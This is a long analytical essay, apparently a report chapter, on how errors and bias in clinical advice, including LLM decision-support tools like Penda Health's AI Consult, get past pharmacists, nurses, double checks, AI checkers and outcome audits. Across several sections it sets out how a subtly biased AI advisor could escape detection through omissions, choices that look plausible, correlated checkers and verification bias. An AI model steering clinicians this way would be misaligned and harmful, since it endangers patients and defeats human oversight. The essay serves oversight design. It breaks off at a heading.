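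The breast-imaging experiment can't settle the question, because every resident received the same kind of advice, a risk estimate with a short interpretation. A proper test would give some doctors a wrong estimate and others an equally wrong instruction, such as "no biopsy needed", and compare how often each group made the wrong decision.

### Unsafe advice and what clinicians do with it

*Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a 2026 review of 31 studies, shows how much the quality of treatment advice depends on the task. Ten of the studies recorded unsafe recommendations. In one, 16% of the AI's plans for treating bacteria in the blood were potentially hazardous. In another, 71% of its instructions for isolating patients with sepsis were incorrect. These figures don't measure how much of the advice a clinician would have followed.

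The best evidence on this comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first version, clinicians clicked a button to ask for advice. The second version, introduced in 2025, reads their notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red signal before they can continue.

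In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the first version of the system and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). The most common problems were an inappropriate drug (54 cases) and failure to mention an important alternative diagnosis (37 cases). The clinician's final notes fully reflected this advice in 25 cases and partly in another 42, an adoption rate of 58%. Follow-up reviews found no patient whom the advice had harmed.

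The 58% overstates how often the tool changed anyone's mind, so comparing it with the 22% of helpful advice that clinicians acted on doesn't show that they preferred bad advice to good. When the researchers reviewed the cases with major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a mistaken test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician "adopts" advice like that by doing nothing, whereas most helpful advice requires a change. But this also means that a biased advisor may not need to persuade anyone. If a clinician habitually prescribes antibiotics for colds, an advisor with the same bias can do harm just by not objecting.

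Checking the responses against official local guidelines would have caught few of these errors. The physicians rated 1,455 of the 1,469 responses as wholly or mostly in line with those guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful ones must have received that rating.

The count of harmful responses also depends heavily on who rates them. Penda's own quality team had earlier rated 99 responses from the first version and called none of them unsafe. At the outside physicians' rate, we would have expected seven or eight. One outside physician accounted for 10 of the 37 cases with major safety concerns.

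In the safety review, nearly every response included both diagnostic reasoning and advice on management, so the tool had about the same opportunity to influence either. In the 552 visits where clinicians changed something after reading the advice, they changed the treatment plan 79% of the time and the list of possible diagnoses 33% of the time. Perhaps a prescription is easier to edit than a diagnosis. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) also found a large effect on prescribing at two Nigerian clinics, where health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients after feedback from an AI. Most of these changes were responses to ordinary or good advice, but they suggest that biased treatment advice would also influence treatment.

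### The second version of the tool

In the study of the second version, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, diagnostic errors fell by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. Treatment errors were much more common to begin with, so the tool prevented more of them, one in every 14 visits compared with one diagnostic error in every 18.

The same figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits conducted without the tool. A small bias in prescribing would be hard to detect among so many errors, especially since two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained a treatment error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

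Penda also learned how little time there is to correct a treatment plan. It first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Some wrote their notes only after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda therefore made the tool respond as soon as a clinician completed a field, and coached staff to write their notes during the visit.

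At first, clinicians left many red alerts unresolved. Penda sent each clinician their rate of unresolved alerts and their rank among colleagues. Weekly coaching and praise for those who used the tool well added to the pressure. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Since the alerts were mostly sound, this probably helped patients. If the advice had been biased, the same campaign would have led clinicians to follow it more often.

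Patients may be poor judges of a biased prescription. Among those who answered follow-up calls, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate drug sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. The researchers suggest that patients were happier when they got the medicine they expected, whether or not they needed it. An advisor biased toward unnecessary drugs could therefore lead to fewer complaints.

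### What the randomised trial could detect

Errors in a patient's notes do not necessarily harm the patient. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the second version with 9,691 patients, whose clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it.

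After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, presumably because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. The trial shows neither a benefit nor a harm, although independent reviewers gave higher ratings to treatment plans written with the tool.

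The interval ranges from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. At Penda, which has about 400,000 visits a year, one more per 1,000 would mean roughly 400 extra failures annually. Like MASAI, the trial measured only a net effect, so good advice could have masked the harm from a bias.

Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, its serious warnings, and judged 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms, and that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety. They cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

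Alastair Denniston, a member of the trial team, noted in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even a real improvement in decisions may barely change outcomes. Worse decisions may also barely change them. When most patients would have recovered anyway, L is small for most wrong treatments, and recovery makes the wrong treatment look right. Wrong treatments would do more harm in cancer surgery or intensive care, so we can't use the Kenyan results to estimate how much harm a biased advisor would do there.

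### The Practice Fusion alerts

None of the tools discussed so far was biased on purpose outside an experiment. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that sold electronic records software to doctors, deliberately built biased alerts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted soliciting and receiving kickbacks from a major opioid manufacturer. It asked for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The manufacturer's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it, and Practice Fusion promised that the extra prescriptions would make the payment a good investment.

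The alerts appeared while a doctor was deciding what to do for a patient. Prosecutors alleged that drug companies could choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when a doctor saw it, and in some cases write the text. Each of these choices could shift prescribing without any false statements. For example, a company could pick the most favourable of several respectable guidelines, or have the alert appear for patients with milder pain.

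The opioid alert was less subtle. In an analysis of the criminal charge, the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2020) notes that the alert conflicted with the guidelines of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Any doctor who looked up the guidelines could have seen this. But an opioid is the right choice for some patients in pain, so no one could have told what the alert was for from a single prescription.

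Practice Fusion's sponsored alerts influenced care for about five years. The Department of Justice refers to "numerous prescriptions" that doctors wrote between 2014 and 2019 after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped to design. The opioid alerts began in 2016. KFF Health News' *Health Tech Company Resolves Allegations It Helped Set Up System* reports that Allscripts, which bought Practice Fusion in 2018, said the settlement concerned conduct from before the purchase. If so, some of the alerts kept running after the arrangements behind them had ended, because the prescriptions continued into 2019.

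A federal investigation exposed the scheme. In its announcement, the department does not explain what first drew its attention to the payments, and it credits no doctor, pharmacist or patient with noticing a change in prescribing. The same prosecutors in Vermont had already brought a case against Greenway, another records company. The Practice Fusion settlement also covered claims that the company had misled the body that certified its software. Investigators may have found the payments while looking into certification, but that is a guess. They describe evidence of payments, contracts and sales promises rather than harm to patients.

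Practice Fusion agreed in 2020 to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil cases. The criminal case was the first against an American vendor of electronic health records. About $26 million settled the criminal charges over the opioid alert, and the rest went toward civil claims, including claims about 13 other sponsored alerts. Connecticut was among the states that joined the civil settlement, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $118 Million Agreement with Practice Fusion* (2020). The civil claims remain allegations, except for what the company admitted in the criminal case.

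Nobody has established how many patients the opioid alert harmed. Doctors would have written some of the prescriptions anyway, and the public account doesn't compare them with similar doctors who didn't see the alert. The software had no aims of its own, and its sellers hid theirs from the doctors who used it. The case therefore shows how long biased treatment advice can last in ordinary practice, but not how an AI with its own aims would behave.

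The settlement requires an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion can use it, but an alert with the same bias and no sponsor would not need that approval.

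## Which errors do later checks catch, and which do they miss?

Pharmacists dispensed the opioids that doctors prescribed after seeing Practice Fusion's alerts. Pharmacists are supposed to catch mistakes, but an ordinary dose of a legal drug for a patient in pain doesn't look like one. Records of everyday drug errors show which mistakes pharmacists and nurses tend to notice.

The clearest records come from two teaching hospitals in Boston. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) covered 11 wards there over six months in 1993. Nurse investigators visited each ward at least once a day, asked staff about mistakes and read every patient's record. Other team members then interviewed the people involved. The team counted only errors that had injured a patient or could have, and found 334.

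A drug order went through four stages. A doctor wrote it, a clerk or nurse copied it onto a medication sheet, the pharmacy sent the drug, and a nurse gave it to the patient.

| Stage of the error | Errors | Caught before the patient | Missed, no injury | Missed, injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering | 130 | 63 (48%) | 26 | 41 |
| Transcription | 40 | 13 (33%) | 25 | 2 |
| Dispensing | 38 | 13 (34%) | 21 | 4 |
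| Administration | 126 | 2 (2%) | 84 | 40 |
| All | 334 | 91 (27%) | 156 | 87 |

Doctors' errors were the most likely to be caught because several people handled the order afterwards. When a nurse draws up the wrong amount at the bedside, only the patient can still catch the error. Nurses caught 55 of the 63 doctors' errors that were intercepted, and pharmacists caught the other eight. Across all four stages, nurses made 86% of the catches.

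*Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (Bates, Cullen and colleagues, 1995) reports on the same incidents but puts the catch rate at administration at 0% instead of 2%, probably because the two teams counted errors differently. Leape's team could assign one incident to several stages. If a doctor ordered an overdose and the patient received it, they counted errors at ordering, dispensing and administration, because the pharmacist and the nurse had each had a chance to stop it. They therefore counted 334 errors in 264 incidents. Bates's team probably assigned each incident to a single stage. They place 34% of the errors behind preventable injuries at administration, whereas Leape's table gives 46% for the same injuries. An error caught at the last moment could then count under administration in one paper and under an earlier stage in the other, and the papers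 differ by only two such errors.

Leape's method also exaggerates the contrast between the stages, since some of the 126 errors at administration were failures to catch a doctor's mistake. But Bates's figures show the same contrast, so Leape's method doesn't fully explain it.

The last column of the table suggests that late errors are no more dangerous overall than early ones. Ordering errors were caught more often than administration errors, but those that nobody caught more often injured the patient. Of the 67 uncaught ordering errors, 41 (61%) caused injury, compared with 40 of the 124 uncaught administration errors (32%). These differences almost exactly cancel, so an error at either stage ended in injury about 32% of the time. Uncaught ordering errors may cause injury more often because a wrong order affects every dose until someone changes it, while a nurse's slip usually affects one.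 The match in overall injury rates may also be partly due to the method, because some injuries count at both stages and the investigators may have overlooked harmless ordering errors.

### Newer figures

In two more recent collections of incident reports, ordering errors were again more likely to be caught than administration errors. Cottell, Wätterbjörk and Hälleberg Nyman (2020), in *Medication-related incidents at 19 hospitals*, classified 740 incidents in Sweden, where at least some of the hospitals had electronic prescribing. Wali, Alqurashi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting clinically significant medication errors*, analysed 6,397 errors at a hospital in Mecca. The table gives the share of errors caught before they reached the patient.

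| Stage of the error | Boston, 1993 | Sweden, 2016–17 | Mecca, 2023–25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering | 48% | 59% (177 of 301) | 98% (4,109 of 4,195) |
| Transcription | 33% | 67% (55 of 82) | 99% (1,676 of 1,689) |
| Dispensing | 34% | 26% (7 of 27) | 64% (36 of 56) |
| Administration | 2% | 14% (47 of 330) | 53% (42 of 79) |

(The Swedish rows for transcription and dispensing cover errors in the medication list and in preparing the drug.)

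The 98% catch rate covers only the errors that staff at these hospitals chose to report, so the rate for all errors may be lower. In Mecca, pharmacists and their assistants had detected 97% of the reported errors. An error usually enters a reporting system like this because someone caught it, so errors that nobody notices are never counted.

*Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, 2024) shows how many errors incident reports can miss. At two Australian children's hospitals, researchers checked 7,785 patients' records for prescribing errors and watched nurses give 5,137 doses. They found 11,302 prescribing errors, of which staff had reported 36. They also saw 2,883 administration errors. Staff had reported none of these, including the 144 that harmed a child.

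Staff had detected 26.1% of the 2,224 prescribing errors that could have been serious. They had detected only seven of the 40 that did harm, but a low figure is expected there because errors stopped in time don't cause harm.

Electronic ordering seems to help a little. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, studied a children's hospital as it replaced paper charts. The records showed signs that staff had noticed 9.3% of prescribing errors under the paper system and 17.3% a year after the change. Some of the increase may only reflect that corrections are easier to find in an electronic record, and staff may notice an error too late to stop it. Much the same team ran both Australian studies, and some patients may be in both, so the studies are not independent evidence.

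These rates are well below Boston's 48%. Investigators who question nurses every day hear about unrecorded catches that auditors reading charts later would miss. Leape and colleagues thought their own figure might also be too low, because a nurse who queries a telephone order before writing it down leaves no trace. For potentially serious ordering errors, a catch rate between a quarter and a half seems reasonable. The pharmacist in the example of 10,000 people caught 40% of the wrong treatments, which is within that range.

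Comparable figures for hospitals that scan barcodes at the bedside are hard to find. *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* reports that dispensing errors fell from 0.0063% of orders to 0.0014% as new technology came in, but we can't work out from that drop what share of errors was caught. In any case, a scanner checks that the drug in the nurse's hand matches the order, so it won't catch the error if an advisor has persuaded the doctor to order the wrong drug.

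### Rules and judgment

In the Boston data, doctors ordered 50 wrong doses, and someone caught 35 of them. Doctors also wrote 15 orders for drugs to which the patient had a known allergy, and nurses stopped ten. In both cases, the nurse can compare the order with other information, such as the usual dose range or the allergy on the chart.

Even then, the check is unreliable. Leape and colleagues found charts in which a doctor had ordered a drug on the line below a recorded allergy to it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors, only 55% of participants spotted a documented allergy, and 55% spotted a drug of the wrong strength or form.

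Of the 130 ordering errors, 65 involved wrong doses or known allergies. Staff caught 45 of those 65 (69%) but only 18 of the other 65 (28%).

That second group includes 25 errors of judgment that Leape and colleagues call "wrong choice", in which the reviewers disagreed with the doctor's choice of drug or dose for that particular patient. The paper doesn't report how many of these were caught. By subtraction, the number is at most 18, and that would require staff to have caught none of the group's other 40 errors, which included drug interactions and wrong routes. The real number is probably much lower.

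Judgment is understandably harder to check. A pharmacist can see that a dose is ten times too high without meeting the patient. To see that a different drug would have suited her better, the pharmacist has to repeat the doctor's reasoning, usually with less information. Pharmacists in Boston sometimes lacked the laboratory results they needed to stop a bad order. In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, an Australian interview study, some participants said that nurses struggled to detect errors caused by the ordering software because they had to infer from the record what the doctor had meant to prescribe.

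Suppose a biased advisor leads to 100 wrong orders, and staff catch errors at the Boston rates. If the orders are all wrong doses, staff will stop 70, and 30 will reach patients. If they resemble the ordering errors that were neither wrong doses nor known allergies, staff will stop 28, and 72 will reach patients. If each error that reaches a patient is equally serious, the second group does more than twice as much harm as the first.

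For a subtly biased advisor, 28% may overstate the catch rate. Leape's reviewers called a choice wrong only if they disagreed with it. If an advisor favours one acceptable drug over another, most of the resulting orders would have satisfied those reviewers and so would not have been among the 334 errors. The catch rate for such orders is probably close to zero, although a pharmacist who fills every prescription for a ward might eventually notice that one drug was being prescribed unusually often. Each order is also likely to do less harm, because the drug is at least acceptable.

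### Actions that nobody took

Almost all of these checks start from an order, so if the advisor mistakenly leaves something out, there may be no order to check.

The Boston study recorded 24 missed doses, all of them at transcription, dispensing or administration, where an order existed and someone could see that nobody had carried it out. At ordering, it recorded no missed doses and only three failures to act on a test result. Doctors surely sometimes failed to prescribe a drug that a patient needed, but the study had few ways to detect this.

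Staff can notice an omission when they have a reason to expect the missing item. The Swedish reports include 67 missing prescriptions. In one case, a patient was already taking warfarin, a blood thinner, but nobody had prescribed it that day or the day before, so its absence was visible. If the patient had needed warfarin but had never been given it, the chart would have looked complete.

Omissions may also be the most dangerous errors that AI models make. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models on 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each case came with a menu of possible actions, and specialists rated how much good or harm each of the 4,249 actions across all cases would do. Both commissions and omissions counted as errors.

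The worst model made at least one potentially severe error in 22.2% of the cases. Across all the models, omissions accounted for 76.6% of the severe errors but only 50.2% of all harmful errors. Omissions would have made up 63.9% of the severe errors even if a system had picked actions at random from the same menu, so the models' own tendency to leave out important actions explains only about 13 percentage points of the 76.6%.

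OpenAI's o3-mini shows how an incomplete plan can look careful. It scored best of all the models at avoiding actions of doubtful value but worst on completeness, recommending every important action in only 28.2% of the cases. A doctor reviewing its suggestions would have found few doubtful ones and might well have been impressed.

The doctor might still think of the missing test on their own. Wu and colleagues measured only what the models recommended, not how often that would happen. But ten internists also worked through 30 of the cases without AI, and their plans were less complete than the average model's by 15.6 points. A doctor who reviews an AI's plan from memory will therefore overlook some of the gaps. In Kenya, where 67 harmful recommendations were wholly or partly reflected in patients' notes, most of the major safety concerns also involved omissions. The models in NOHARM date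 from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may leave out less.

Patients sometimes notice gaps that staff can't see. O'Dowd, Lydon and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying hot spots for harm and blind spots across the care pathway*, analysed 230 complaints about general practice in Ireland, which described 432 problems. Of these, 131 (30%) arose where patients enter or leave a practice's care, such as when they couldn't get an appointment or never got a referral or follow-up test. They classed 161 of the 432 problems (37%) as omissions. Each additional problem in a complaint doubled the odds that the patient reported harm, and often only the patient had been present for all of them.

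O'Dowd and colleagues defined these blind spots beforehand. They decided that staff see little of the entry and exit points, and that all complaints about listening, communication or the quality of care would count as omissions. They didn't compare what patients and staff had noticed, so their figures show that patients made many complaints about the entry and exit points, but not that staff were unaware of the problems.

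Complaints are also a poor check on a biased screening advisor, even though screening is an entry point. A patient who can't get an appointment knows it and can complain, but the woman with the score of 38 sees no reason to, because she has a letter saying that all is well.

### How an earlier stage weakens a later check

What happens early on can also change how hard people look for errors later. The discussion so far has assumed that this scrutiny is fixed.

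In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) studied 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a blood clot in the lungs, which needs different treatment. Before the doctor saw the patient, a nurse briefly noted the reason for the visit. The note usually mentioned only breathlessness, but in 4.1% of visits it also mentioned heart failure.

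| After adjustment for differences between patients | Note mentioned heart failure | Note didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Had the usual blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors were about a third less likely to test for a clot when the note mentioned heart failure. Patients with and without the mention turned out to have clots about equally often, but doctors found about one in five of the clots at the first visit when the note didn't mention heart failure and only about one in 15 when it did. This last comparison rests on very few patients, since before adjustment about two of the roughly 4,400 visits with the mention (0.05%) led to a clot diagnosis.

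Nurses didn't mention heart failure in these notes at random. Patients whose notes mentioned it had had it for longer, had been in hospital for it more often, and had fewer of the known risk factors for a clot. Doctors may have tested them less because they were less likely to have a clot. Ly and colleagues adjusted for the differences recorded in their data and compared visits to the same doctor, but a doctor also sees things the data don't include, such as swollen legs.

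Their best reply is that the 30-day rates were nearly the same, so the mention of heart failure doesn't seem to have helped predict clots. But the estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes the possibility that patients with the mention had up to about a fifth fewer clots. That would justify some reduction in testing, though perhaps not by a third. These patients may also have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart was troubling them again, and the doctors may have been responding to the patients instead of the note. Nobody knows whether the delays harmed anyone.

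If the note did influence the doctors, it did so with accurate information, since all of these patients had heart failure. A subtly biased advisor could steer a diagnosis in the same way, by putting a true and relevant fact at the top of its summary and leaving the doctor to draw the conclusion. An auditor who checked the summary for false statements would not catch this.

In the formula for harm, u, the share of errors that later checks miss, therefore depends on both the later stage and the information it receives. The same emergency doctor is more likely to catch an error when the note mentions only breathlessness than when it also gives a cause. Ly and colleagues suggest showing doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis. Similarly, physicians in Xu's dermatology study deferred less to the AI when they had made their own diagnosis first.

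### Two checks that miss the same errors

A second check, the usual remedy for an unreliable first one, helps much less when the two checks' failures are correlated, meaning that both miss the same errors.

Suppose a pharmacist and a nurse each miss 30% of wrong orders. If their misses are unrelated, the miss rates multiply, and 9 of every 100 wrong orders get past both.

Now suppose that 20 of the 100 wrong orders are plausible and 80 are crude. The pharmacist misses 90% of the plausible ones and 15% of the crude ones, and so does the nurse. Each of them still misses 30 overall (18 plausible and 12 crude). But the number that gets past both is now:

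20 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 16.2 + 1.8 = 18

Twice as many errors get through as before, and nine in ten of them are plausible. The pharmacist and nurse haven't influenced each other, so their misses coincide only because the same orders are hard for both.

If a biased advisor makes only plausible errors, 81 of every 100 get past the same two people. A hospital that tested its staff on an ordinary mix of errors would find each of them missing 30%, and might expect only 9 of every 100 to get past both.

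Real checkers do influence each other. For decades, many hospitals have had two nurses check certain drugs. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021), researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children. The nurses usually did the required double-checks, but rarely independently. Most checks were "primed", because the second nurse already knew what the first expected to find. Compared with a check by one nurse, primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

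When nurses double-checked without being required to, errors were rarer and less serious, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2020). Nurses may check more thoroughly when they choose to, or the nurses who choose to may be more careful anyway. The researchers only observed, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, gives some reasons why checks become primed. Nurses were short of time and colleagues, and many of the drugs were familiar. One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is fairly reasonable as a guard against random slips, because someone has already checked the dose several times. But it fails against a systematic error, because a dose that was wrong on Wednesday is still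 wrong today, and each signature makes the next nurse less likely to question it.

The wider evidence on double-checking is thin. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review that found only three good studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses double-checked. Junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague, and each nurse may rely on the other to be careful. Hospitals have rarely managed to carry out an independent second check, so this evidence doesn't show that one would be useless.

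### AI models as checkers

An AI model might be a better second checker than a person because it doesn't get tired or defer to a senior nurse. Wu and colleagues tested AI checkers on the NOHARM cases. One model wrote the advice, and one or two others revised it with instructions to prevent harm. The best five teams of three scored 8.0 points higher on safety than the best five single models. That comparison may overstate the teams' advantage, because the researchers tried many more teams than single models and then picked the best of each.

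Teams of three different models from three companies tended to be safer than teams of three copies of one model. We would expect this if copies of a model overlook the same errors. The evidence is only indirect, though, because a safety score doesn't measure how often two models missed the same error, and a mixed team also has more chances to include a strong model.

The best team started with Llama 4 Scout, which scored worst of all the models at avoiding actions of doubtful value. Gemini 2.5 Pro and then LiSA 1.0, a system that looks up medical sources, revised its advice. This weakness may matter less in a first model because a reviewer can cross out unnecessary tests more easily than think of missing ones. That explanation is a guess based on a single team.

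It is therefore probably worth buying the checker from a different company than the advisor, but that doesn't make the two independent. Their developers may have trained them on the same medical literature and on records with the same flaws, such as the skewed pulse oximeter readings. If so, the checker won't flag advice that relies on the flawed data.

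## Can a good final result hide harm done on the way?

If later checks miss so many errors, a hospital might prefer to judge an advisor by how patients end up. This takes little work, because the final diagnosis is already in the record. It is also fairly objective, because a biopsy either finds cancer or doesn't, while two good doctors can disagree about whether a patient needed a scan on her second day in hospital.

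A hospital that looks only at results assumes that a patient with the right final diagnosis was safe before she got it. It also assumes that it will eventually learn the truth about everyone the advisor assessed, and that the advice did not cause the result.

The woman with the lump shows how the first assumption can fail. Suppose her doctor follows the advice to wait, and the next scan leads to a biopsy that finds cancer. Her record now contains a correct diagnosis but no measure of the six-month delay, which gave the tumour time to grow.

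### Right diagnosis, risky route

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen and colleagues measured how often AI systems reach the right diagnosis after giving unsafe advice. They replayed 300 cases step by step: 96 admissions to the heart ward of a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 similar admissions from the American database MIMIC-IV, and 108 exam-style cases from the ASCENT benchmark. At each step, each system received only the findings available by then and its own earlier decisions. It had to name the diseases it suspected, recommend tests and treatments, and decide whether the patient could go home. The team tested seven systems on the Chinese cases and four on the others, for 1,289 runs in all.

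An AI judge rated every decision. To correct its figures, people with clinical backgrounds rated a sample of 300 runs, with three raters per decision, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. The scale for potential harm ran from 0 (none) to 3 (possible death or permanent injury). A decision was *potentially unsafe* if it scored 2 or more, meaning that following it could credibly have led to clinically significant harm, such as a delayed treatment or a complication that needed more care. One dangerous recommendation or omission was enough, even if the rest of the decision was sound.

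| Source | Average decision points per case | Runs with an acceptable final diagnosis that included a potentially unsafe decision | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese hospital | 4.8 | 55.2% | 43–67% |
| MIMIC-IV | 5.8 | 76.2% | 60–88% |
| ASCENT | 2.7 | 39.6% | 26–55% |

These percentages count runs, so the same patient can appear several times. In the Chinese cases, 11.3% of the runs with an acceptable final diagnosis included a decision with potential for severe harm.

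The three sources differ partly because their cases differ in length. If each decision had an independent 25% chance of being unsafe, a run with four decisions would have a 68% chance of including at least one unsafe decision. A moderately unreliable system can therefore produce a high percentage if it has to decide many times. Length isn't the whole explanation, because 40.5% of the Chinese runs with an acceptable diagnosis included an unsafe decision among the first two. The choice of systems also matters. For the three systems that worked alone on all three sources, the Chinese figure was 63.6%.

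The accuracy of a system's final diagnoses was a poor indicator of its safety. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its Chinese runs, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe decision. Gemma-3-27B got the final diagnosis right more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but a larger share of its successful runs were unsafe.

Leaving out something urgent was the most common failure, accounting for 42.0% of those the physicians identified in the Chinese cases. Settling on a diagnosis too early came next at 15.0%. The share of potentially unsafe decisions rose slightly, from 23.0% at admission to 28.0% in the middle of the stay and 29.0% at the last checkpoint before discharge. But an unsafe decision at discharge, like a false all-clear at screening, is especially hard to correct.

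### How much weight the audit can bear

None of these decisions affected a patient. Chen and colleagues rated what could have happened if someone had followed the advice, and a doctor would have rejected some of that advice. They rated only the AI systems, so we can't tell whether the doctors who treated these patients would have scored better.

Mistakes along the way also affected the final diagnosis less in the replay than they would in real care. The systems received the results of tests that the real doctors had ordered, whether or not the systems had asked for them. A system could fail to request an essential blood test on day one, receive the result on day two and still reach the right diagnosis. In a hospital that relied on the system, the result might never have arrived, and the final diagnosis might have been wrong too. The audit shows that a system can give unsafe advice and still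 reach a good final diagnosis, but the percentages may not apply to a hospital where the advice determines which tests are done.

Clinicians also disagreed about what counts as harmful. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the raters reached 0.63 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable but only 0.23 on potential harm. In a pilot study, ten raters judged the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether each could cause moderate or severe harm was 0.16. With so little agreement, the six-point rise between admission and discharge is weak evidence that later decisions are riskier.

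The AI judge called 50.0% of all decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% by the physicians' standard. Of the decisions it rated severe, the physicians rated 71.0% less severe. The judge and the raters all knew each patient's final diagnosis, which can make an earlier omission look more obvious than it was. They were instructed to guard against this, but nobody can fully ignore a known outcome.

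Using an AI judge for all the rating would spare a hospital a lot of human work, since the sample of 300 runs alone took 4,116 human ratings, but the hospital would then investigate about twice as many decisions as physicians thought necessary. Correcting the first error also wouldn't make the rest of a stay safe, since new unsafe decisions often followed in the paper's separate experiment with corrective feedback.

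Another test by Chen and colleagues shows most directly how scoring by the final diagnosis can mislead. They gave five systems the complete record, including results from later days, but asked them to decide as if it were still the earlier day. The systems' working diagnosis matched the final one in 90.9% of decisions, up from 87.4%, but the share of decisions that were defensible given what could be known at the time fell from 69.7% to 41.9%. At admission, for example, Gemma-3-27B ordered fewer urgent tests and more treatments, presumably because the record already contained the test results. The AI judge supplied the defensibility ratings, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

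### People whose results nobody learns

At screening, there is often no final result. Suppose the advisor screening the 10,000 people in the earlier example, 100 of whom are ill, becomes biased toward clearing people. Doctors test everyone it flags and nobody else, and for simplicity their test is always right.

| | Without the lean | With the lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ill people flagged | 90 | 80 |
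| Healthy people flagged | 990 | 495 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 8.3% | 13.9% |
| Known cases that the advisor had flagged | 90 of 90 | 80 of 80 |
| Ill people cleared, unknown to the clinic | 10 | 20 |

The advisor now misses twice as many ill people, but it looks better to the clinic than before. It still seems to catch every case, and it raises half as many false alarms. The clinic finds ten fewer cases, but could easily attribute that to chance or to a healthier group of people.

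Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias* and have known about it since at least the 1970s. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals, and another that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

Machine learning researchers call a closely related problem *selective labels*, a name Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced in their 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*, which uses bail as its example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether that person would have come back for trial. A researcher testing whether an algorithm would have made better decisions therefore has no results for jailed defendants. Those defendants may also differ from the released ones in ways that the judge noticed but nobody wrote down.

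D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the same problem at a company that made small loans. If a loan officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but if the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

The same asymmetry affects when a clinic should test a screening advisor. While radiologists alone decide whom to recall, the clinic can run the advisor in the background and check which women with detected cancers it would have cleared. Once the advisor's score decides who is recalled, those women are sent home and the clinic loses that evidence. The best time to look for a bias toward clearing is therefore before the clinic starts using the advisor, although even then it can't see the cancers that both the radiologists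 and the advisor missed.

### Missing results can create a bias

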